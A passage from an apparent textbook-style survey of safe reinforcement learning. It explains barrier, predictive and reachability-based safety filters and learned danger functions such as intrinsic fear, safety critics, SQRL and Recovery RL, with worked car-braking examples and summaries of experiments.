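Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly far from the edge, where $h$ is large, but only slowly near the edge and not at all at $h = 0$. In discrete time the condition becomes $h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the system may lose at most a tenth of its remaining margin in each step.

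The filter looks for the permitted action closest to the one that the learner proposed:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \|a - a_{\text{RL}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(s,a) \ge -\alpha\,h(s).$$

For many machines, an action affects the rate of change linearly. The constraint is then linear too, and the problem is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve at every control step.

The car's reachability value, $h = x - v^2/8$, can serve as a barrier function. If the car brakes at $u$ m/s², then $\dot h = -v + (v/4)\,u$, and the condition becomes

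$$u \ge 4\Big(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\Big).$$

The table gives the braking that each filter requires at 10 m/s if the learner proposes not to brake.

| Distance to the wall | Switching filter | Barrier, $\alpha = 1$ | Barrier, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 m | 0 | 1 m/s² | 0 |
| 17.5 m | 0 | 2 m/s² | 0 |
| 15 m | 0 | 3 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |

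The barrier filter brakes earlier and more gently, and a larger $\alpha$ makes it act more like a switch. Braking earlier restricts the learner more, because a car at 20 metres is not yet in danger.

A barrier function has to account for the time the system needs to respond, as well as describe the failure states. If $h = x$, the distance to the wall, its rate of change is $-v$ regardless of braking. At 10 m/s and 5 metres from the wall, with $\alpha = 1$, no action satisfies the condition. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, had a similar problem with a wheeled robot, because steering does not immediately change its distance from an obstacle. They measured the distance from a point slightly ahead of the robot, which moves sideways as soon as the robot turns.

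*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combines barrier functions with reinforcement learning for systems whose dynamics are only partly known. A Gaussian process learns the unknown part, and the filter requires the barrier condition to hold even at the pessimistic end of the Gaussian process's error bars. If the motors are too weak to satisfy the condition, the filter may violate it by an amount $\epsilon$, with a very large penalty. The system then stays, with high probability, within a slightly larger set, where $h \ge -\epsilon_{\max}/\eta$. For example, with $\epsilon_{\max} = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, $h$ could fall as low as −0.2.

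Cheng and colleagues also changed how the agent learns. If the policy's action would drive a car into an obstacle and the filter steers round it, an ordinary update would still start from the policy's action, which the car never took. They therefore train a second network to predict the filter's past corrections, and add its output to the policy's action before the filter checks it. The next policy then starts from the corrected behaviour, and the filter needs to correct less over time.

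Their first task was to balance a simulated pendulum within one radian of upright, using a model whose mass and length were both 40 per cent too high. The filtered agents never left the safe region, and the filter was inactive by the end of training. Without a filter, the same algorithms violated the limit badly while learning. In the second task, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a row and had to stay at least 2 metres from its neighbours. Almost every unfiltered run had collisions, while the filtered runs had none. One of the two learning algorithms never found a good driving policy even with the filter, but it still drove safely. In both tasks, the researchers supplied a valid safe set in advance, which they acknowledge is a significant assumption because such sets are hard to compute.

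An agent that relies on a barrier filter may learn nothing about the danger, as Carr and colleagues found with shields. In experiments by Guerrier and colleagues, a robot trained behind the filter reached its goal reliably, but drove through the obstacle once they removed the filter. Penalising the robot for differing from the filter's action, without correcting its own action, taught it neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle. The robot learned to do both when the filter's influence faded out during training.

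The 2026 version of *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* lists feasibility and deadlock as the main open problems for barrier filters. A filter is infeasible when no available action satisfies all its constraints, for instance when one obstacle requires a left turn and another a right turn. Deadlock can occur when an obstacle stands directly between a robot and its goal. The smallest correction may be to slow down rather than turn, so the robot stops in front of the obstacle.

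### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter does not need a formula for the whole safe set. It needs only a small *terminal set* in which a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, such as a car at a standstill. At each step it looks for a plan that leads there. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate the search as

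$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \|a_{\text{RL}} - a_0\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_{i+1} = f(s_i,a_i),\quad s_i \notin F,\quad s_N \in S_{\text{term}},$$

together with limits on the actions. The filter works as follows.

1. Find a plan of $N$ actions that avoids all failure states and ends in the terminal set. If several plans qualify, choose one whose first action is closest to the learner's proposal.
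2. Carry out only the first action, and then search again from the new state.
3. If no new plan exists, continue with the rest of the previous one. After the last action, the system is in the terminal set, and the simple controller takes over.

If the model is exact, one successful search at the start is enough to keep the system safe forever, by the same argument as in recovery-based shielding. That method uses a fixed backup controller, while the predictive filter can plan a new escape route from each state.

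Suppose the car's filter plans in steps of half a second and assumes a braking limit of 4 m/s². At 10 m/s and 25 metres from the wall, the learner proposes not to brake. The car would travel 5 metres during the step and could then stop in another 12.5 metres, so the filter accepts. At 17 metres, the same proposal would leave only 12 metres, which is too little. The smallest sufficient correction is to brake at 0.37 m/s² for this step. That leaves no spare distance, so the car has to brake at the full 4 m/s² from the next step on. The filter can be almost as abrupt as a switch because the search minimises only the change to the first action.

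The plan must also be long enough for the car to stop. In four steps of half a second, the car can lose at most 8 m/s, so at 10 m/s the filter would find no plan even if the wall were a kilometre away.

If the model is inexact, the real system drifts away from the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger compensate by making the constraints stricter the further ahead they apply. At step $i$, the limits shrink by the fraction

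$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\rho^{\,i/2}}{1-\rho^{\,1/2}},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the safety margin, and $\rho$ describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation. A smaller $\rho$ means faster correction. They proved that for any such margin there is some level of model error below which the system stays safe with the chosen probability. The filter also avoids plans that pass through states where the model is too uncertain.

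In their test, a simulated pendulum had to swing up from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. After eight attempts, about 30 seconds in total, it succeeded without a violation. The filter intervened less often as the model improved, and the same learner broke the limits without the filter. The values $\rho = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, which came from simulations, shrink the terminal set by 38 per cent at the end of the 20-step plan, according to the formula. At 58 steps the margin would exceed 100 per cent and leave no permitted states, so a longer plan does not always give the learner more freedom.

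Another way to handle model error is *set-based reachability*, which follows every state the system might be in rather than a single predicted one. Suppose the car's speed is between 9.8 and 10.2 m/s, its measured position may be off by 0.2 metres, and its brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s². Under full braking it will stop between 9.4 and 13.2 metres ahead of its measured position. If the wall is more than 13.2 metres ahead of that position, the braking plan is safe.

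With more variables, the exact set soon becomes too complicated to store, so the computer encloses it in a simpler shape. A common choice is the *zonotope*, the set of points

$$c + \beta_1 g_1 + \dots + \beta_k g_k, \qquad -1 \le \beta_j \le 1,$$

with a centre $c$ and vectors $g_j$ that describe the uncertainty. If the dynamics are linear, the computer obtains the next set by multiplying $c$ and each $g_j$ by a matrix, and it adds new vectors for the disturbance. For nonlinear dynamics, it also adds vectors to cover the approximation error. The shape always contains the true set, so the check never approves an unsafe plan as long as the model's bounds hold. It may reject a safe one, however, and the surplus tends to grow with the length of the plan.

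The model's bounds can also fail. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, note that a small deviation from the model can leave a predictive filter without any valid plan. They add a second optimisation that permits constraint violations but penalises them. It always has a solution, and its actions lead the system back towards states from which the original filter works. They proved that the resulting penalty is a kind of barrier function. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) applied predictive filters to neural-network models of the dynamics.

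### How the three filters compare

All three methods require a definition of the failure states and a rough model of how the system moves. They differ in what else the designer has to supply and in when the computation happens.

| | Reachability filter | Barrier filter | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | Bounds on the disturbance | A valid barrier function | A terminal set and its controller |
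| Computed offline | The value of every state | Little, once somebody has found the barrier function | The safety margins for the plan |
| Computed at each step | A look-up | A small quadratic program | A complete plan |
| Typical correction | None, then the safest action | Gradual | Small at first, then possibly abrupt |
| First braking at 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 22.5 m with $\alpha = 1$ | 17.5 m with half-second steps |

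The distances in the last row depend partly on the settings. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the predictive filter would begin to brake at 13.5 metres. The reachability filter's distance of 12.5 metres is based on the assumption that it can react instantly.

The reachability filter gives the learner the most freedom because its safe set is the largest possible. A barrier function usually certifies a smaller set. However, Oh and colleagues point out that a reachability value with a well-defined slope everywhere is also a valid barrier function, so a filter can combine the largest safe set with gradual corrections, as in the car example. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) similarly compares several filters that rely on a backup controller by the set of states in which each does not intervene.

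Gradual corrections matter most when the filter shares control with a person. Oh and colleagues tested a gradual filter with 83 people in a racing simulator, using a value function learned from data. Drivers felt more in control, more comfortable and more satisfied with this filter than with one that switched at the last moment, and the gradual filter was at least as safe. It also improved safety and satisfaction compared with no assistance. The drone's unsteady hovering at the edge of its safe set suggests that abrupt switching can also be a problem when a learning algorithm is in control and comfort doesn't matter.

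Predictive filters adapt to new conditions more easily than reachability filters. When the road gets wet, a predictive filter needs only a new braking limit in its model, but a reachability filter has to recompute all its values. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, avoid this by making road friction and track shape inputs to a single value function. The lowest friction coefficient they considered, 0.4, limits braking to about 3.9 m/s², close to the limit of the weak brakes in the example.

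In simulation, the filter kept a car within the boundaries of 11 tracks not used in the computation, across the full range of friction. Its intervention rate stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the rates for filters computed for each track. A full-size car with the filter also stayed within the track boundaries in every test session, both with a professional driver who was trying to reach the edge and with an autonomous racing controller. These results come without a proof of safety because a neural network approximates the value function. The filter must also be given an estimate of the road's friction, and an overestimate makes the safe set too large.

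## Learned danger functions: fear models and safety critics

The filters in the previous section need a model of how the system moves. Such a model is hard to write for a robot hand turning a cube, but it is easy to recognise afterwards that the hand has dropped the cube. Learned danger functions are trained on this failure signal.

### What the estimate refers to

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall, and its brakes can stop it within 10 metres. A novice driver forgets to brake one time in five, and an expert one time in a thousand. The table gives four possible measures of danger at two distances from the wall.

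| Distance to the wall | Share of the novice's visits followed by a crash within 1 second | Failure probability, novice | Failure probability, expert | Failure probability, safest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 5 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 5 metres from the wall, the car crashes under every policy. At 15 metres, the danger estimate depends on how danger is defined. A function that measures closeness in time to past crashes gives 0, because the car needs at least 1.5 seconds to reach the wall. With a two-second window it would give 0.2. The probability of failure under the current policy changes as the agent improves, so the agent's earlier estimates go out of date. Only the probability under the safest policy matches the definition of a dangerous state, but to learn it the agent has to discover how the safest policy would behave.

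Intrinsic fear, the oldest of the methods below, measures how close a state is to failure in time. Most safety critics estimate the probability of failure under the current policy. Other danger functions estimate the worst future safety margin.

### Intrinsic fear

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) tried to stop agents from repeating disasters they had already learned to avoid. They worked with the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning on past experience stored in a replay buffer.

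Suppose the replay buffer holds the latest 10,000 steps. Once the agent has learned to avoid a cliff, it records no more falls, and after 10,000 steps the buffer contains none. Each update still changes parameters that all states share, but no data remain to correct the value estimates near the cliff. Those estimates can drift upwards until the agent walks over the edge again. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it disappears from the buffer with the fall. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, since falls become an ever smaller share of the data. A Q-table does not forget in this way, because changing one entry doesn't change the others.

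Intrinsic fear adds a second network, the fear model $F(s)$, with its own memory.

1. **Sort the states.** When an episode ends in catastrophe, the last $k_r$ states go into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The number $k_r$ is the *fear radius*. With a radius of 5 and a crash after 100 states, 5 states count as danger and 95 as safe.
2. **Train the fear model.** After every step, $F$ learns to output 1 for states from the danger buffer and 0 for states from the safe buffer, with equal numbers of each. Catastrophes are rare enough for the agent to keep all the danger states.
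3. **Penalise the target.** The DQN learns from the target
$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$
where $\lambda$ is the *fear factor*. (Lipton and colleagues leave out $\gamma$ in their version.)
4. **Phase in the fear.** The fear factor rises from zero to its full value over a set number of steps, which made training more stable.

The fear penalty applies to every state within the radius at once, whereas an ordinary penalty propagates back one state at a time. Some states within the radius are not strictly dangerous, because a careful agent could still escape from them.

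The output of $F$ is also not a true probability, because half of its training examples come from the danger buffer. Suppose 1 per cent of all visited states precede a catastrophe, but one state does so 5 per cent of the time. After balanced training, a perfect classifier would give that state a score of 0.84 rather than 0.05. The scores would still rank states correctly.

### How much reward fear can cost

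Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on the reward that an agent gives up. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the average reward per step, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that an optimal policy $\pi^*$ is in the danger zone. If $\tilde\pi$ is the best policy for the penalised reward, then

$$\eta(\tilde\pi) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon.$$

The proof starts from the optimal policy, which loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ to the penalty, so its penalised score is at least $\eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$. The policy $\tilde\pi$ has the best penalised score, so its score is at least as high. Because the penalty only subtracts, the true reward of $\tilde\pi$ is also at least $\eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$.

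With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With $\lambda = 40$, a value used in one of the experiments, the bound reaches 1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.025, and no policy can lose more than 1 per step anyway. The theorem is most useful when good behaviour stays well away from danger. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave, but causes a catastrophe if it goes slightly closer than the best shave. An optimal barber spends much of its time in the danger zone, so $\varepsilon$ is large. The theorem also doesn't limit the number of catastrophes, only the lost reward.

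A further theorem shows that the expected loss from errors in the fear model shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, but the constant is large. The proof bounds the classification error by $3200\,(d + \log(1/\delta))/N$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the classifier and $1 - \delta$ is the confidence level. For a very simple classifier with $d = 10$, the bound needs about 4 million examples to guarantee an error below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

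### Results with intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to bring out the forgetting. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 up or down at each step, with random noise of about the same size. The reward is the player's position, but going over either edge is a catastrophe. A DQN soon learned a good policy, but then began always moving uphill and repeatedly fell off. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

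| Environment | Fear radius | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | 5 | No more falls after at most 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | 20 | Far better than the DQN |
| *Seaquest* | 5 | More reward, about as many lost lives |
| *Asteroids* | 5 | More reward and fewer lost lives |
| *Freeway* | 5 | Learned quickly, while the DQN scored nothing |

The Cart-Pole experiments show why the radius matters. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps while others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model reacted exactly five moves before each failure, when it was already too late to save the pole. In the good runs, it often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could distinguish mild danger from certain failure. Replaying catastrophes to the DQN more often, without a fear model, did not help.

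On *Seaquest*, Lipton and colleagues suspect that the agent found it worthwhile to trade lives for points, as it can with any penalty.

### Storing every mistake

An agent could avoid forgetting its catastrophic mistakes by keeping a list of them. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) presents ShieldPPO, an agent that uses such a list as a shield. It stores every state and action that led to catastrophe and never takes the same action in the same state again. The agent has to make each mistake once, but if several agents share a list, only one of them has to make it.

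ShieldPPO was tested on a grid where some squares may contain lava. Reaching the goal earned 10 points and stepping into lava lost 1,000. ShieldPPO was the only method to find the optimal policy, and it never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated one within 200 episodes. Two versions of a risk-averse baseline made fewer mistakes overall, but only because they hardly moved. Ten agents sharing a list found the optimal policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate lists.

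The grid suits a list unusually well because the agents could not see the lava, only a code for the current layout, so nothing they learned about one layout applied to another. A list would work poorly in a continuous world, where an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. Shperberg and colleagues note that a trained classifier could generalise to new situations, but might block safe actions or let the agent repeat old mistakes.

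Their agent also receives a label that identifies the catastrophic action, which is a strong assumption. If a corridor's only exit leads over a cliff, the mistake was entering the corridor, perhaps a hundred steps before the fall. Lipton and colleagues use a crude rule that blames the last $k_r$ states, whereas a safety critic learns from data how to assign the blame.

### The safety critic

A *safety critic* estimates the discounted probability of future failure. Let $c(s) = 1$ in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and suppose that failure ends the episode. For a policy $\pi$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ reserved for safety,

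$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, c(s_{t+k})\Big].$$

At most one term in the sum can be 1, because nothing follows a failure. If $s_t$ is a failure state, the sum is 1. Otherwise its first term is 0, and the remaining terms are the same sum as seen from the next step, multiplied by $\gamma$. Together the two cases give the Bellman equation

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c(s_t) + \big(1-c(s_t)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

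With $\gamma = 1$, the value is the probability of ever failing. This equation averages over the next actions that the policy would take, whereas the equation for reward uses the best next action. A neural network learns the danger function by moving its estimate for each recorded step towards the right-hand side of this equation.

This lets the critic combine information from different episodes. Suppose one episode goes from A to B and ends safely, and another goes from C to B and then crashes. A classifier trained to label whole episodes would label A safe. A critic with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives B a value of 0.45, because half the visits to B led straight to a crash. It gives A about 0.41, because A leads to B.

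### What discounting hides

The discount factor makes distant failures look unlikely. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain failure 20 steps away has a value of $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, the same as a 12 per cent chance of failing right now. If the alarm threshold is 0.3, the alarm sounds only 11 steps before the failure, because $0.9^{11} \approx 0.31$ and $0.9^{12} \approx 0.28$. A car moving at 10 m/s, with ten steps per second, travels 11 metres in that time. This is enough for good brakes, which stop the car in 10 metres, but not for the weaker brakes of the previous section, which need 12.5.

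The critic gives even less warning when failure is uncertain. The delivery robot's short route has a failure probability of 0.2, twice the tolerated 0.1. If the hazard lies 20 steps along the route, the critic's value at the start is $0.2 \times 0.12 \approx 0.024$, so the robot sets off. The value rises above 0.1 six steps before the hazard, which helps only if the robot can still turn round.

A discount factor closer to 1 makes the critic warn of danger earlier, but its risk estimates become less precise. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) found in *Recovery RL* that when the discount factor was too high, the critic predicted risk across the whole map and could hardly tell safe states from unsafe ones.

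Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, cancel the discount instead. Their function estimates how well the safest policy would do, by taking the maximum over actions. The agent earns up to 1 per step for staying away from failure, and a failure at step $t$ costs

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^t(1-\gamma)}.$$

The penalty, discounted back to the start of the episode, is always $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$, which is more than all the safe rewards together. The value is therefore positive if the agent can stay safe and negative if it cannot. Before discounting, the penalty grows from 82 at step 20 to more than 370,000 at step 100, so episodes have to be short.

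In practice, the learned boundary was above zero. For a simulated car steering around a forbidden circle, the best threshold was about 67. With it, the filtered agent was safe in every test episode and earned an average reward of 7.1, compared with 2.8 for an equally safe Lagrangian method. A soft silicone limb, bent by heated wires, needed a threshold of 90. The model used for training had a typical error of 15 degrees, and the limb's bending limit was only 30 degrees. The filter kept the limb within that limit, but Sue and colleagues describe the result as very conservative.

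### SQRL: masking risky actions

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), a method that trains a safety critic where failures do little harm and then uses it to protect the agent on a harder task. During pre-training, the agent practises an easier task, for example in simulation, and the critic learns from the agent's failures. During fine-tuning, the agent learns the real task. At each step it samples several actions from its policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, and picks one of the rest. If none is left, it takes the least risky action it sampled. Fine-tuning also uses a Lagrange multiplier to train the policy to propose fewer actions that exceed the threshold.

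The critic's risk estimates depend heavily on its training data. If half the data at 15 metres from the wall come from the novice and half from the expert, a critic that averages over them estimates the risk at about 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, it would prevent the expert from taking an action with a risk of 0.001. Early policies in reinforcement learning are usually much worse than the novice, so a critic trained on the whole history overestimates the risk. SQRL therefore trains the critic on recent episodes in which the mask was already active. During pre-training, the agent also prefers actions just below the threshold, because these are the most informative about where the boundary lies.

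Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted failure probability stays below $\epsilon$ throughout fine-tuning, given four assumptions. The critic must be exact, and any action that can lead directly to failure must do so with probability above $\epsilon$. The pre-training data must cover every state and action the agent meets later, and every safe state must have a safe action. The experiments do not rely on these assumptions, and assuming an exact critic removes most of the difficulty.

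They tested SQRL in three simulated environments:

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Failures while learning the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal past two lava pits | A modified version of the task | Falls in 1% of episodes |
| Four-legged robot running at 0.3 m/s | Running at 0.4 m/s | Falls about 5% of the time, against about three times that without the critic |
| Robot hand turning a cube | Larger turns | Fewest drops of any method |

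On the cube task, the agent without a critic dropped the cube more often but became better at turning it, so the mask was probably too cautious. The threshold gives some control over how cautious the mask is. In the lava world, the agent took the long way round with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and went straight between the pits with $\epsilon = 0.2$.

### Recovery RL: switching to another policy

Masking can only choose among actions that the task policy proposes. Thananjeyan and colleagues train a separate recovery policy solely to lower the critic's risk estimate. If the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Both the critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations, which a person can stage under supervision.

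The task policy must also learn from steps that it did not control. If it proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy turns the robot away, the algorithm relabels the step as if the proposal had caused the result, so the task policy learns that this proposal leads to a detour. Without the relabelling, the agent rarely completed its task. Cheng and colleagues dealt with the same mismatch between proposed and executed actions in barrier filters by predicting the filter's corrections.

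The experiments covered six simulated domains: two open areas with obstacles, a maze, a maze seen through a camera, and two versions of lifting a block without toppling its neighbours. In a physical experiment, a surgical robot guided by 48-by-64-pixel images had to come within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. In simulation, the comparison included an unconstrained agent and five safe methods: SQRL, a fixed penalty for violations, and three methods that add the critic's estimate to the objective with different weights.

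Thananjeyan and colleagues report that Recovery RL balanced success and safety 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method. The figure compares the ratio

$$\frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}.$$

An agent with 99 successes and 4 violations scores 20, and one with 99 successes and 49 violations scores 2, so the first is "ten times more efficient". The ratio ignores scale, so 9 successes with no violations score 10, the same as 99 successes with 9 violations. On the physical robot the factor was 3, but that test had only three runs per method and compared Recovery RL with only one safe baseline, a Lagrangian method.

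The settings also favoured Recovery RL somewhat, because the other methods used the critic discount factor and threshold chosen to suit Recovery RL, although their penalty weights were tuned separately.

The table gives the longest warning that each critic's settings allow before an inevitable failure, and the share of the remaining violations that happened while the recovery policy was already in control.

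| Domain | Discount factor | Threshold | Longest warning | Violations during recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 98% |
| Lifting a block, moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps | 27% |
| Maze with camera | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 58% |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 0% |

In the maze and the simpler lifting task, the critic nearly always detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the failure. A two-step warning may have been too short. On the surgical robot, the critic missed the danger every time. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest using the alarm to call a human supervisor when recovery is hard to learn, but a supervisor would need more than a few steps to react.

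*Failure-Aware RL* (2026), a method for real-world robot manipulation, replaces this kind of critic with one meant to predict further ahead. The new critic is based on a world model, which compresses observations into a compact state and predicts how that state will change under future actions.

### Conservative Safety Critics: overestimating on purpose

A network's estimates are least reliable for actions that the agent has rarely tried. If the critic underestimates their risk, the mask lets them through. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to overestimate. They add a term to its training loss,

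$$\alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

where $Q_C$ is the critic's estimate and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. Making this term small raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. An untried action therefore starts out looking risky, and its estimate falls only when experience shows that it is safe.

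The agent samples up to 100 actions per step and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk among those below a threshold $\epsilon$. The threshold depends on recent failures:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat V_C),$$

where $\chi$ is the tolerated failure probability and $\hat V_C$ is the average number of failures per episode in the last round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\chi = 0.03$ and $\hat V_C = 0.01$, the threshold is 0.0002. If the agent fails more often than $\chi$ allows, the threshold becomes negative, no action passes, and the agent takes the least risky one it has sampled.

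The critic also constrains policy updates, much as in CPO. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability after each update is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + B - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is a sampling error, $B$ is the overshoot from CPO's guarantee, and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate. At the settings in the earlier example, $B$ was 140. To cancel it, the critic would have to overestimate by 1.4 on average, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Overestimation helps in principle, but at such settings the bound does not rule out any failure rate.

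The experiments used five simulated tasks: steering a point past traps, steering a car past traps, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, pushing a block without leaving an area, and walking on four legs. The method had up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier ones, with similar or better reward. Even with $\chi = 0$, the agent failed quite a few times early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate, but the failure rate fell quickly within about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent that learns about failure only from its own experience has to fail a few times.

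### Four uses of the same signal

These methods differ less in how they estimate danger than in what they do with the estimate.

| Use | Examples | What happens to a risky action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise the reward | Intrinsic fear | The agent takes it, but later values it less | Enough reward can outweigh the penalty |
| Mask actions | SQRL, Conservative Safety Critics | The agent picks another action from its own policy | All the sampled actions may be risky |
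| Switch policy | Recovery RL | A separate policy takes over | The recovery policy may be too weak or start too late |
| Constrain updates | SQRL, Conservative Safety Critics | The agent takes it unless a mask stops it, and later policies choose it less often | The limit holds only on average |

Penalties and constrained updates affect only what the agent learns, so the agent can still execute an action that its critic rates as dangerous. Masks and switches take effect immediately, and they can protect a policy that has learned nothing about safety. With Sue and colleagues' filter, for instance, an agent that acted at random stayed safe in every test episode.

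The Recovery RL experiments are the most direct comparison, because most of the methods used the same critic. Switching performed better than masking and the methods that changed only the objective, but its performance depended on how well the agent could recover. On the lifting tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model did much better than one that simply followed the critic.

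### Predicting a fixed number of steps ahead

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) returns to predicting whether failure will come soon, as Lipton and colleagues did. It trains a critic to predict whether a walking robot will stay upright for the next $H$ steps. Every step gets a label, and falls further in the future get less weight in training. Safe and unsafe data again go into separate buffers so that the critic does not forget old failures as the robot improves.

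Five networks make the prediction, and the method averages the most pessimistic ones. A further training term, modelled on control barrier functions, discourages sudden drops in predicted safety between safe steps. The filter then changes the proposed action $u_0$ to

$$u = u_0 + \frac{\max(0,\ c - a^\top u_0)}{\|a\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda_s}\; a,$$

where $a$ is the direction in which predicted safety rises fastest, $c$ is the level that $a^\top u$ must reach, $\sigma$ is the disagreement between the networks, and $\lambda_s$ is a constant. If the action already meets the requirement, nothing changes. Otherwise the filter moves it just far enough, or slightly less if the networks disagree. The filter thus corrects less when the critic is less certain, which avoids pointless interference but could also weaken the response to an unfamiliar danger. The policy trains with the filter and learns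 to propose actions that need little correction.

Ju and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation, on a four-legged robot that had trained on flat ground. They added noise to its actions, pushed it harder than in training, and moved it to uneven terrain. With the filter, the robot fell less often than it did with no filter or with a learned barrier function. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With one step the filter reacted too late, and with 50 it became too cautious.

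The critic also warned of falls earlier than SafeFall, a published fall predictor. It gave 30 steps' warning on flat ground, compared with 12 for SafeFall, and 25 on uneven ground, compared with 17. On flat ground, the critic reportedly missed 8 per cent of unsafe episodes and raised false alarms in 7 per cent of safe ones, compared with 17 and 2 per cent for SafeFall. These error rates are harder to interpret because they would imply an accuracy above 90 per cent, but Ju and colleagues give about 62 per cent for both predictors.

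*Arrive and Survive* (2026) uses the same minimal signal, the fact that an episode ended in failure, for agents that learn to reach goals. Such an agent learns which future states tend to follow its actions. If the training data include only the futures that happened, a risky action can look too good because the steps lost to an early failure are missing. The method estimates how much of the future is lost to failure and lowers the action's value accordingly, which improved both survival and success at reaching goals. It applies only where failure ends the episode, so it can't learn from damage that doesn't, such as when a robot scrapes a wall and drives on.

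## Danger functions that learn reachability values

Safety critics estimate a probability of failure. Other danger functions learn the reachability value from experience, much as Q-learning learns the expected return, because computing it on a grid requires a model and is feasible only with a few state variables.

### Why Q-learning cannot use the exact equation

Without disturbances, the reachability value satisfies

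$$V(s) = \min\big\{\,\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\,\big\},$$

where $\ell$ is the margin to failure. Q-learning works for rewards because the ordinary Bellman equation is a *contraction*. If two learners start with different guesses and both apply the equation, the largest gap between their guesses shrinks by at least a factor of $\gamma$ each time, so both end up with the same answer. The reachability equation has no discount factor. The gap may never shrink, and the equation can have several solutions.

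The row of five cells from the section on reachable sets shows the problem. A vehicle can stay on cells A and B indefinitely, and their correct values are 4 and 3. Suppose a network starts with an estimate of −1 for both. The best next value is then −1, so the minimum in the equation is also −1, and the update never corrects the estimates. The grid computation avoids this problem because it starts from $V = \ell$ and only ever lowers the values. A neural network starts from arbitrary values, and training on one state shifts its estimates for others, so it can get stuck at wrong values at any point in training.

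### The discounted safety equation

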